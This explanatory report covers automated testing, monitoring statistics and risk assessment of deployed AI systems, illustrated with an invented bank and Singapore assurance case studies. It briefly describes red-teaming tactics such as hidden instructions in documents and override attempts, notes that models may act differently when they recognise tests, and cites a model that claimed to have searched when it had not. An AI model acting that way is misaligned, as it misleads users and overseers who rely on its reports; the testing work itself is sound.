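# Automated testing and quantitative risk assessment of deployed AI systems

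## Why test an AI system after it has been deployed?

Automated testing of a deployed AI system uses software to repeatedly measure how the system behaves while people are using it. Quantitative risk assessment uses these measurements to estimate how much harm the system is likely to do. Ordinary software tends to fail visibly, such as when a page does not load or a payment is rejected. An AI system can stay online and keep returning well-formed answers while those answers get worse for some or all customers. Checks on uptime and speed do not catch these problems, which Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call silent failures in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources.

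### The system and the model inside it

An organisation has to test more than the model. A model is a function that a computer has learned from data, such as one that takes a loan application and returns an estimated probability of default. A deployed system is the model in real operation, together with its data, prompts, tools, filters and users.

Suppose a hypothetical bank uses a credit model to decide 8,000 loan applications a month (all figures here are illustrative). The bank also relies on records bought from a credit bureau, a cut-off for refusing loans, and staff who can overrule a refusal. A separate customer-service agent handles 100,000 conversations a month. The agent uses a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. The bank rents this model from a supplier through an API, a connection that lets one program call another.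 It adds written instructions (the system prompt), tools for looking up an account or blocking a card, and filters that stop forbidden replies.

A change to any of these parts can make the system perform worse even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints about its programming assistant to three changes in the software around the model. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. A bug discarded the record of earlier reasoning at every turn of a resumed session instead of once. A new line in the system prompt capped the length of replies. Customers who called the same models directly through the API were unaffected. The prompt change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3 per cent drop on one test only when it ran a broader set after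 the complaints.

### What tests before release miss

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists three ways that inputs change after release, which earlier tests cannot capture: data shift over time, people adapt to what the system does, and people find unplanned uses for it. At the bank, a rise in interest rates would change both who applies for a loan and which borrowers repay, but a model trained on data from calmer years would keep scoring applicants as before. Such changes are usually called drift.

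A system can also give different outputs for the same input. A language model draws each word from a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely word and so give identical answers, but *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that it often does not. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on financial tasks, 16 times per condition, and counted two answers as the same only if every character matched. At temperature zero, two small models, one of them made by the researchers' employer, IBM, gave identical answers every time, while a much larger model did so in only 12.5 per cent of runs. Many of the differing answers may have been equally good, since a correct answer can be worded in more than one way. The cause of the variation still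 matters to testers. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic, so one customer's answer can depend on how many other people are sending requests at that moment.

An AI system can also perform worse with real users than it does when tested alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to three language models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. When 1,298 people in the UK worked through the same scenarios, those with help from one of the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time, and did worse than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information. The models are now old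 and the study covered only medicine, but the same problem arises when a customer tells a bank's AI agent "my card doesn't work" and doesn't mention that she is abroad.

A bank that rents its model is also affected by the supplier's changes to it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine give their models dated or numbered names, but only five document a name that lets a customer stay on one fixed version. None published information that would let an outsider check whether the model currently in use is the one described in the safety documents. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model since May 2024.

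It is harder to establish how often such changes happen. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) over more than four months. Each check requested a single token (a word or piece of a word) and recorded the model's token probabilities, since a shift in them suggests that something behind the API has changed. The checks found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Two providers declined to give details when the researchers asked, so the changes remain unconfirmed. Even an improved model can do worse on some tasks. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) discusses "negative flips", tasks on which a newer version does worse although its average score has risen. If the bank's customers mostly ask about those tasks, the newer version will serve them worse despite its higher average.

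Better tests before release help predict how often a model will misbehave after it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release. Where the real frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and both methods applied, the forecasts had the right direction 92 per cent of the time. Forecasts from an older kind of test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, had the right direction 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Conventional tests are also easy to recognise as tests. A detector built on one of OpenAI's models classified at least 98.9 per cent of conventional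 test transcripts as evaluations, against 5.4 per cent of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference may behave differently in real use.

The newer method also gets some forecasts wrong. In one misbehaviour, the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. More importantly, the method relies on records of an earlier deployment. When the team used a public collection of older chats instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. An organisation that does not monitor its current system therefore has worse data for testing the next one.

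The Brazilian bank Nubank divides testing similarly. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe simulated customers who talk to each candidate version of the bank's card-service agent. Versions that pass go on to a trial with real customers. Simulated and real scores were highly correlated across four deployed versions. Four versions are weak evidence of a correlation, and the team works for Nubank and the simulator's vendor, but they claim only that simulation is a good screen and rely on the live trial for the final decision. Their caution seems right, given the differences between simulated and real users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users are politer than human ones, ask more questions, and are especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants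 with simulated patients, the scores rose and matched the human results only weakly.

### What NIST AI 800-4 found

There is much more agreement that monitoring is necessary than on how to do it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) set out to map the problem for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the material from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring. NIST counts any kind of measurement as monitoring and considers a system deployed once it is partly in operation, so a pilot with a few hundred customers qualifies.

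| NIST category | What it asks | An example at the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Is the share of wrong credit decisions rising? |
| Operational | Is the service steady across its infrastructure? | Does the agent still reply promptly on payday? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Do customers understand the agent's answers? |
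| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Can a fraudster talk the agent into unblocking a stolen card? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Does the bank keep the records that the law demands? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Does automated lending shut a whole district out of credit? |

NIST's list of obstacles common to all six categories begins with the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, or what an organisation should do after a monitor flags an anomaly. A common standard is hard to write partly because monitoring depends so heavily on how a system is used, and a metric that suits a credit model is meaningless for a chat agent.

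This testimony, taken from notes and from papers published up to June 2025, describes what practitioners find difficult. It does not measure how well any method works. The later review by Naveed and colleagues is consistent with this testimony. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 did not formally evaluate it, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested it in live production. None of the 94 sources in the review covered a whole system from incoming data to business outcome.

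### Bias, hidden reasoning and unpredictable behaviour

Bias can make AI systems hard to monitor even when standards exist. A system is biased when it treats one group of people worse than another without good reason. The bank's credit model might refuse women more often than men with the same finances, or its agent might misread customers who write in dialect. Overall accuracy can be high in both cases because the errors affect a minority of people.

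Such faults would be easier to find if someone could inspect the system's reasoning, but it is hidden. The bank can see the application and the decision, but the system gets from one to the other using thousands or billions of learned numbers, none of which means "refused because of income". Separate methods can produce an explanation, but someone then has to check whether it is true.

Behaviour is unpredictable when small or irrelevant differences change the result, or when the system fails in a way nobody had thought to list. In a study by Bean and colleagues, two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A tester who tried only one of those wordings would have passed or failed the model by chance.

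### Ground truth, and why it comes late

A tester needs ground truth, meaning the right answer or the real outcome, to judge whether an output is wrong. Developers can build ground truth into a test set before release. Naveed and colleagues observe that once a system is in operation, ground truth may arrive late, never arrive, or disappear because somebody acted on a warning.

The credit model has all of these problems. Suppose the bank counts a loan as bad if the borrower falls three months behind within the first year. The bank learns the outcome of a loan granted in January the following January, and by then the model has decided about 96,000 more applications. Applicants whom the bank refuses never borrow, so it never learns which of them would have repaid and cannot tell which refusals were wrong. And if the bank reschedules the debt of a borrower in difficulty, it can prevent a default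 that the model correctly predicted.

In most cases, waiting does not reveal whether the customer-service agent followed the bank's rules. Someone has to read the conversation and check. Reading 100,000 conversations a month at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours, the work of about thirty full-time staff, so the bank reads only a sample.

### Samples and confidence intervals

Say reviewers pick 400 of the month's conversations at random and find a wrong answer in 20 of them, or 5 per cent. Another 400 would probably have given a slightly different figure. This accidental difference between a sample and the whole is sampling error, and a confidence interval expresses its likely size. For a proportion *p* in a sample of *n*, a common approximation to the 95 per cent interval is

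*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 400, the interval runs from 2.9 to 7.1 per cent, or between 2,900 and 7,100 wrong conversations a month. The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the bank drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width requires reading four times as many conversations, 1,600, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

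Small samples give very wide intervals. The 12.5 per cent consistency that Khatchadourian and Franco measured corresponds to 2 runs out of 16. The approximation above would put the lower limit below zero, which is impossible, so they used the Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, and obtained 3.5 to 36.0 per cent. The model is clearly inconsistent, but 16 runs are too few to show precisely how inconsistent. These intervals do not account for reviewers' errors or for a sample that is not random. If the bank read only conversations that ended in a complaint, a larger sample would narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

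### Risk

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so an error rate alone does not measure it. Suppose the bank's agent misstates a branch's opening hours in one conversation in 50, or 2,000 times a month, and reveals one customer's account details to another in one conversation in 200,000, or once every two months. The first error is 4,000 times as frequent, but almost everyone at the bank would consider the second a greater risk. Formulas for combining probability and severity need an estimate of each.

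For severe and rare harms, the probability estimate is the least reliable part of a risk assessment. If reviewers find no disclosure of account details in their 400 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or 750 conversations a month. Automated graders can read far more conversations than people can, but they can still miss harms that are rare enough. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The invented bank would take more than eight years to hold 10 million conversations.

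## How is a running system tested automatically?

Automated testing starts from a record of what the system has done. The organisation draws samples from this record, reruns a fixed set of test cases whenever something changes, tries new versions on a few users and attacks the system with hostile prompts. Software grades the results and passes the doubtful ones to people.

Many of the practical examples below come from Singapore. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), started the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. In July 2025 the two bodies turned it into an ongoing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Both schemes pair organisations that use generative AI with outside testing firms.

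### Logs and samples

For each credit decision, the bank's log should hold the application, the score, the cut-off, the model version and any change made by staff. The bank can add the borrower's repayment record a year later. For the customer-service agent, the log should hold each message and reply, the version of the system prompt, any documents the agent looked up, and every tool call with its inputs and result.

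Naveed and colleagues point out that a tester who sees only a satisfactory final answer can miss loops, needless tool calls or an unsafe action along the way. For example, the bank's agent might open somebody else's account by mistake before it blocks a customer's card and correctly tells her so. Testers had trouble in four of the 17 pilot projects because they could not trace the application's intermediate steps in enough detail, and in five because of confidentiality, privacy or security rules.

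A random sample of the log gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but contains few of the rarer conversations. If 2 per cent of the bank's conversations involve blocking a card, a random 400 will include about eight of them. The bank can instead draw 200 card-blocking conversations and 200 others, then weight each group by its share of the traffic. If reviewers find errors in 10 per cent of the card-blocking conversations and 4 per cent of the others, the overall rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 4%, or about 4.1 per cent. An unweighted average would give 7 per cent, which is far too high.

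### Regression tests and trial releases

A regression test is a fixed set of cases that testers rerun after every change to check that what worked before still works. The bank would add a case each time it found a new fault in operation. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) suggests test sets of at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Sets of this size catch only common faults. If a system passes all 50 randomly chosen prompts, its failure rate on similar prompts could still be almost 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

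Testers need to rerun the whole set after a repair, because fixing one fault can cause another. The AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes a sandbox test of an AI system that a medical school in Singapore uses to play patients, so that students can practise taking a history. The testing firm, Knovel Engineering, asked it 29 clinical questions in each of three sessions, in a warm, a neutral and a curt voice. After the school's fixes, the system was better at resisting attempts to override its instructions, but its handling of English and Chinese had become less stable.

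A new version that passes can go to a small share of real users while the rest stay on the old one. The bank should assign customers to the two versions at random, since volunteers may ask different questions from everyone else. Even so, a short trial detects only large differences. If reviewers read 400 conversations from each version and both have an error rate near 5 per cent, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points, so the trial could easily miss a rise from 5 to 7 per cent. Checking the figures every day and stopping at the first bad result would eventually produce a false alarm by chance alone.

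### Simulated users and hostile prompts

Simulated users let testers try situations that are rare in the log or have not happened yet. JobStreet, a recruitment site, uses a language model to tell job seekers how well they fit a vacancy. For the sandbox test in the AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, the testing firm AIDX wrote 100 artificial candidates and 900 reworded versions of them, and JobStreet's parent company paired them with real vacancies. AIDX then checked each claim in the output against the candidate's profile for hallucinations (statements the model made up). It also compared the outputs for differently worded versions of the same candidate. The work took 40 working days, including 15 to build the test sets. People still had to check samples of the candidates and the automatic grades, because one badly written instruction could have spoiled thousands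 of cases.

Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave. At the bank, a tester might pose as a member of the fraud team or hide an instruction in a document that the agent will read. In automated red teaming, a second model writes an attack, examines the reply and revises the attack. Testers report either the share of attacks that succeed or the average number of attempts before one succeeds. Neither figure estimates how often the system fails in ordinary use, because few customers try to break it.

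Sending large numbers of prompts indiscriminately is a poor way to find rare failures. If a failure occurs 0.01 per cent of the time, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* independent prompts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, so a tester needs about 92,000 prompts to catch it with 99.99 per cent confidence. Both the Foundation's report on the pilot and IMDA's Starter Kit wrongly put the number at about 10,000, which gives only 63 per cent confidence. The correct figure strengthens their argument that testers should search where failures are likely.

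### Grading and escalation

A person or a program must decide whether each output is acceptable. Fixed rules are the cheapest method and give the same result every time. For example, a short program can check whether the bank's agent called the card-blocking tool before telling a customer that her card was blocked. Testers cannot use fixed rules to judge whether an explanation was clear or a refusal was reasonable. For these questions, many testers use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another AI system's outputs. It receives the conversation, the grading criteria and sometimes an example of a good answer, and returns a grade, often with a reason. Testers used LLM judges in 13 or 14 of the 17 pilot projects (the Foundation's table and text give different numbers).

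IMDA warns that LLM judges can grade the same output differently on different runs, favour longer answers, and share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect. The accounting firm PwC, which took part in the pilot, adds that a judge may be biased when it uses the same family of models as the tested system, though PwC had not observed this in its own work. The AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025), about an insurer's system, concludes that LLM judges are viable but "unreliable without additional safeguards".

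Some errors come from ambiguous criteria. Testers often grade "faithfulness", or how well a reply fits the documents behind it. The Foundation notes that this can mean either that the documents support the reply or only that they don't contradict it. If the bank's agent promises that a transfer will arrive within an hour, and the documents don't mention timing, the reply fails under the first definition and passes under the second. Before relying on a judge, the bank should have experts grade a sample and compare their grades with the judge's. It should then rewrite the instructions where the grades differ and check agreement on new conversations.

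Escalation rules determine which cases people see. In the pilot described in the AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025), experts reviewed only high-risk replies with low automatic scores. This saves the experts a lot of reading, but they never see a serious fault that the automatic grader scored highly. The bank could send every suspected disclosure of account details to a person immediately, and also have people read a random sample of the conversations that the judge passed.

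### Systems that retrieve documents and agents that act

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to the model along with the question. When the bank's agent misquotes an overdraft fee, the search may have found last year's price list, or the model may have misread the current one. These faults need different repairs, so testers check separately whether the retrieved passages contain the answer and whether they support each claim in the reply. IMDA recommends testing the parts even when the final answers look good, because a model can answer correctly from memory after the search has returned irrelevant documents. Testers can run one part on its own, or remove it and measure how the system's results change.

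When the system is an agent that takes actions, testers also have to check whether it chose the right tool, passed the right inputs, had permission, and left the accounts in the right state. They should do this in a copy of the system with invented accounts, because blocking a real card would harm a customer.

Memory also complicates testing, because one bad input can affect later work. The AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* describes a sandbox test of Earlybird, a company whose agents read invoices and match them to bank transactions. When the system recognises a pairing, it reuses the stored match without analysing it again, so it could repeat a wrong match indefinitely. Knovel Engineering used about 100 documents to test single tasks and sequences in which earlier transactions could influence later ones. Hostile documents did not affect later work in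 these tests. Knovel still recommended safeguards around stored classifications, and Earlybird sends uncertain and unmatched transactions to a person.

### Correcting the judge's errors

A judge that makes mistakes will give the wrong error rate even if it grades every conversation. Suppose the bank's judge grades all 100,000 conversations in a month and flags 4 per cent of them. In earlier comparisons with human reviewers, the judge flagged 80 per cent of conversations that contained an error (a sensitivity of 0.80) and passed 98 per cent of those that did not (a specificity of 0.98).

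If *p* is the true error rate, the judge flags 0.80*p* correctly and 0.02(1 − *p*) by mistake, and the two together make up the 4 per cent. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) ≈ 2.6%.

About 2,560 conversations therefore contain an error. The judge catches about 2,050 of them, misses 510, and wrongly flags about 1,950 conversations that have no error. Almost half of the flagged conversations are error-free because conversations without errors are far more common than those with them.

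The corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's measured accuracy. It would be 1.3 per cent with a specificity of 0.97 and 3.8 per cent with 0.99. Yet testing the judge on 400 sound conversations measures a specificity of 0.98 only to within about 1.4 percentage points. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires faulty conversations, and a random sample of 400 conversations would contain only about ten. If the judge catches eight of the ten, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 49 to 94 per cent. Sensitivity and specificity may also change when customers ask new kinds of question or the supplier updates the judge's model.

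Prediction-powered inference avoids relying on old values of sensitivity and specificity. The bank takes the judge's rate for all conversations and adds the average difference between human and judge on a random sample from the same month, counting 1 for an error and 0 for none. Say reviewers read 500 conversations and find errors in 13, or 2.6 per cent, while the judge flagged 21 of the same 500, or 4.2 per cent. The corrected rate is

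4.0% + (2.6% − 4.2%) = 2.4%.

A poor judge does not bias this estimate if the sample is random and the reviewers are right, but it does make the estimate less precise. Suppose the judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty conversations and ten sound ones. The human-minus-judge difference is then +1 in two conversations, −1 in ten and 0 in the other 488. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.154, so the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × 0.154/√500, or 1.35 percentage points. The interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.8 per cent.

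The 500 human labels alone would have given 2.6 per cent with a margin of 1.40 points, so adding 100,000 automatic grades barely improved the estimate. The judge's grades differed from the reviewers' on 12 conversations, nearly as many as the 13 that contained errors. A judge used in this way greatly improves precision only if its mistakes are much rarer than the errors it is meant to detect.

The bank can get more from the same labels by giving the judge less weight. The estimate can also be written as 2.6% + *w* × (4.0% − 4.2%), where *w* = 1 gives the result above and *w* = 0 ignores the judge. In this example the margin is smallest when *w* is about 0.52, which gives an estimate of 2.5 per cent. If the pattern of disagreement stays the same, larger labelled samples would give these margins:

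| Conversations labelled by people | Reading time at three minutes each | Margin from people alone | Margin with the judge at full weight | Margin with the judge at weight 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 hours | ±1.40 points | ±1.35 points | ±1.05 points |
| 2,000 | 100 hours | ±0.70 points | ±0.68 points | ±0.53 points |
| 8,000 | 400 hours | ±0.35 points | ±0.34 points | ±0.26 points |

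The judge has already graded every conversation, so only more human labels can narrow the interval, unless the bank improves the judge.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI, or were about to, with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these 33 were in Singapore and the rest were in eight other jurisdictions. Each tester had to be independent of the organisation that built or ran the application, and test the whole application as well as the model inside it. Twelve of the applications served staff and five served outside users. Accuracy was a priority in 15 projects. Most testers ran only a few hundred cases, and suitable test data was difficult to find or generate in 13 projects.

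The Foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows how firms test these systems but not how often the systems fail.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) covers a chatbot that answers travellers' questions at Singapore's Changi Airport. One testing firm, PRISM Eval, sent it about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, including hate, illegal activities and physical harm. An LLM judge scored each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and PRISM Eval counted a score of 3 or more as a successful attack. The firm could measure how many steps an attack took, but it had no accepted threshold for judging whether the result was good enough for a public chatbot. It compared AskMax with bare language models, an imperfect comparison because AskMax also has filters and document search.

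A second firm, Guardrails AI, simulated about 100 conversations on each topic the chatbot covers. It used automatic graders to look for hallucinations, toxic language and needless refusals. The hallucination grader split each reply into separate claims and checked them against the airport's documents. The graders needed three or four rounds of adjustment before they matched the criteria agreed with the airport, and people then checked a sample from every topic. The team also changed its priorities midway, after the simulated conversations revealed recurring problems that the original plan had not emphasised.

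Testers at Changi General Hospital worked largely without an LLM judge. The hospital's application reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts eight facts such as the number of polyps, and recommends follow-up under a US guideline. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) explains how the testing firm SoftServe wrote the guideline as a computer program and compared the application's facts and recommendations with experts' answers for about 100 past reports. Some recommendations were right although the extracted facts were wrong, because several combinations of facts lead to the same advice. Testing only the final recommendation would have missed these errors. SoftServe left some unusual cases out of the program, and the team considered 100 reports too few to represent the variety of real ones.

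Standard Chartered had PwC test a tool that drafts emails to wealth-management clients. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports that LLM judges were flexible, but that writing realistic and varied test cases took considerable effort and knowledge of wealth management. *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) describes the testing of an internal chatbot at UOB, another bank. The testers repeated the same prompts and used reference answers for simple questions. Questions that required reasoning also needed explanations from experts.

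The Foundation concluded that human experts are critical at every stage of testing. They decide which risks matter, choose the measures, label the test data, check the automatic graders and interpret the results. It also found that organisations underestimate how much of the experts' time this takes. The conclusion rests on participants' experience in early 2025, and nobody compared tests run with and without experts. Better models may since have taken over some of the labelling. But in the hospital project, someone had to decide how much each fact in a summary mattered, and better grading would not remove that decision. A general-purpose score may weight every fact equally, but a doctor knows that the wrong number of polyps can make the whole summary useless.

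### The Starter Kit and the sandbox

IMDA used the pilot's lessons in its Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. The consultation draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Version 1.0, from January 2026, added bias in decision making. IMDA lets each organisation choose its own pass mark, because a medical application needs greater accuracy than a general enquiry service. The guidelines mainly cover testing before release, but an organisation can rerun the same tests on a running system.

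The sandbox opened on 7 July 2025. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each test lasts up to three months and leads to a published case study but not regulatory approval. The AI Verify Foundation does not require participants to publish their test results. The foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. This total seems to include the pilot, since the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. In May 2026 Singapore also announced a programme to accredit testing firms.

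The AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* describes a sandbox test of an assistant that gives staff of a Thai banking group information about insurance and benefits. The firm Vulcan combined 11 threats, 29 attack techniques and four forms of language (English, Thai, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters) to make 1,276 test cases. Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English, though the sample was small. Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often, but Vulcan found that the assistant had not fully understood those prompts, so the lower success rate did not show better protection.

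The assistant was supposed to give facts without advice, but it named specific shares when Vulcan prompted it in Thai for the best ones to buy. It also blocked well-known sensitive topics, such as insults to the monarchy, more reliably than it avoided prejudice against people from rural Thailand. An English-only test would have missed the difference between languages. A low attack success rate would have been misleading without a separate check that the assistant understood the question.

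## How can a monitor tell real deterioration from chance?

The bank now has a monthly estimate of its agent's error rate, with a margin of sampling error. If the estimate rises from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent, the agent may have become worse, or the sample may by chance contain more bad conversations than usual. The credit model is harder to judge because the bank learns the outcomes a year late and until then can examine only the applications. In both cases the bank needs a rule for deciding when the evidence justifies an alarm.

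### Two kinds of drift

Drift can change a system's inputs, which statisticians call covariate shift, or the relation between inputs and correct outputs, which they call concept drift. Suppose the bank advertises at universities and the share of applicants under 25 doubles. This is a large covariate shift, but the model's error rate stays the same if it predicts repayment as well for young applicants as for everyone else.

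Suppose that applications look the same as they did last year, but a recession has begun and the default rate among applicants with a certain profile has risen from 4 to 8 per cent. The model still estimates 4 per cent, and no comparison of old and new applications can reveal the mistake. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), which deals with fraud models and similar systems, acknowledges that this limits every method that works without labels (the ground truth for each case).

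The size of an input change is also a poor guide to the harm it does. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones, including images that were blurred or had a zigzag drawn across them. Only moving the digit within the image consistently did serious damage, although people would arguably find that distortion the least troublesome. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore argue that a monitor should ignore benign shifts and raise an alarm only when performance falls by more than a chosen amount.

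### Measuring a change in inputs

Credit analysts often measure input drift with the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into bins and compare each bin's old share, *p*, with its new share, *q*:

PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*).

Say 50 per cent of the bank's applicants used to have low incomes, 30 per cent middle incomes and 20 per cent high incomes, and the shares are now 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The index is

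(0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50) + 0 + (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063.

By custom, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites earlier work showing that these thresholds ignore both the sample size and the number of bins. With ten bins and 100 applications in each period, chance alone would push the index above about 0.34 in one comparison out of twenty. With 8,000 applications in each period, the equivalent figure is about 0.004. The bank's 0.063 therefore counts as "no substantial change", even though chance would be very unlikely to produce a value that high in samples of 8,000. The thresholds roughly describe the size of a shift, but they cannot show whether it is accidental or whether the model now makes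 more mistakes.

A two-sample test checks whether the difference between two samples is larger than chance would usually produce. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which give the share of cases at or below each value. In the example, 50 per cent of the earlier applicants and 40 per cent of the later ones had low incomes, a gap of 10 percentage points. For two samples of *n* cases each, the gap is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/*n*). That threshold is 19 points for samples of 100 and 2.2 points for samples of 8,000, so the test would miss this shift in the small samples and easily detect it in the large ones. In very large samples, even trivial shifts are significant.

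*AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after its release, shows with real data how much sample size matters. It applies a drift score, based on Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests of 34 patient features, to batches of patients from two hospitals. At the lower of its two alarm thresholds, the score flagged every batch of 500 or more patients from the second hospital, with no false alarms on batches from the first. It missed some smaller batches. The results show that the hospitals' patients differ, but a model could still work equally well at both.

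Input monitoring is most useful when it points to a fault that someone can fix. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients with chronic conditions will need hospital care. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's monitor detected a shift in one of these inputs, a blood test result. It had been stable until the test kit changed in March 2023, then moved away from its old range over the next 18 months.

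### Why repeated checks mislead

A test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If the bank runs thirty independent tests in a month, one each day, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79, or 79 per cent.

The bank could divide the 5 per cent equally among the thirty tests, allowing each a false alarm probability of 0.17 per cent. This would keep the overall probability of a false alarm below 5 per cent. But the bank would have to fix the number of tests in advance, and the error rate on any given day would have to rise about 1.8 times as far to trigger an alarm.

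A monitor often recalculates one figure as data accumulate, so successive tests share most of their data. This overlap slows the build-up of false alarms but does not stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated streams of data with a constant average and calculated an ordinary lower bound designed to fail 10 per cent of the time. It met that target when they checked each stream once. When they rechecked it as each stream grew to 1,000 observations, the share of streams with at least one failure soon passed 10 per cent. An anytime-valid bound, which is designed to hold across all checks at once, stayed within the limit. It was also tighter than ordinary bounds that divided the error allowance among the checks.

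### Sequential risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas built a complete monitoring method on such bounds. They use "risk" more narrowly than is usual in this subject, to mean the average loss per case. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the risk is the error rate. The method uses five quantities, shown here for the bank's agent, with reviewers reading 100 random conversations a week.

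| Quantity | Meaning | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal risk, *R*₀ | The true error rate under the conditions in which the bank approved the agent | Estimated at 5% (50 errors in 1,000 conversations) |
| Upper bound, *U*₀ | A value that *R*₀ does not exceed, with 97.5% confidence | 6.5% |
| Tolerance, *ε* | The increase that the bank is willing to accept | 2 percentage points |
| Running risk, *R̄ₜ* | The average of the true error rates in all *t* weeks since release, (*R*₁ + … + *Rₜ*)/*t* | Estimated from the weekly reviews |
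| Lower bound, *Lₜ* | An anytime-valid bound that stays at or below the running risk in every week, with 97.5% confidence | Recalculated every week |

The bank raises an alarm in the first week when

*Lₜ* > *U*₀ + *ε*,

which here means when the lower bound passes 8.5 per cent. By then even a cautious estimate of the current average is worse than a generous estimate of the old error rate plus the tolerance.

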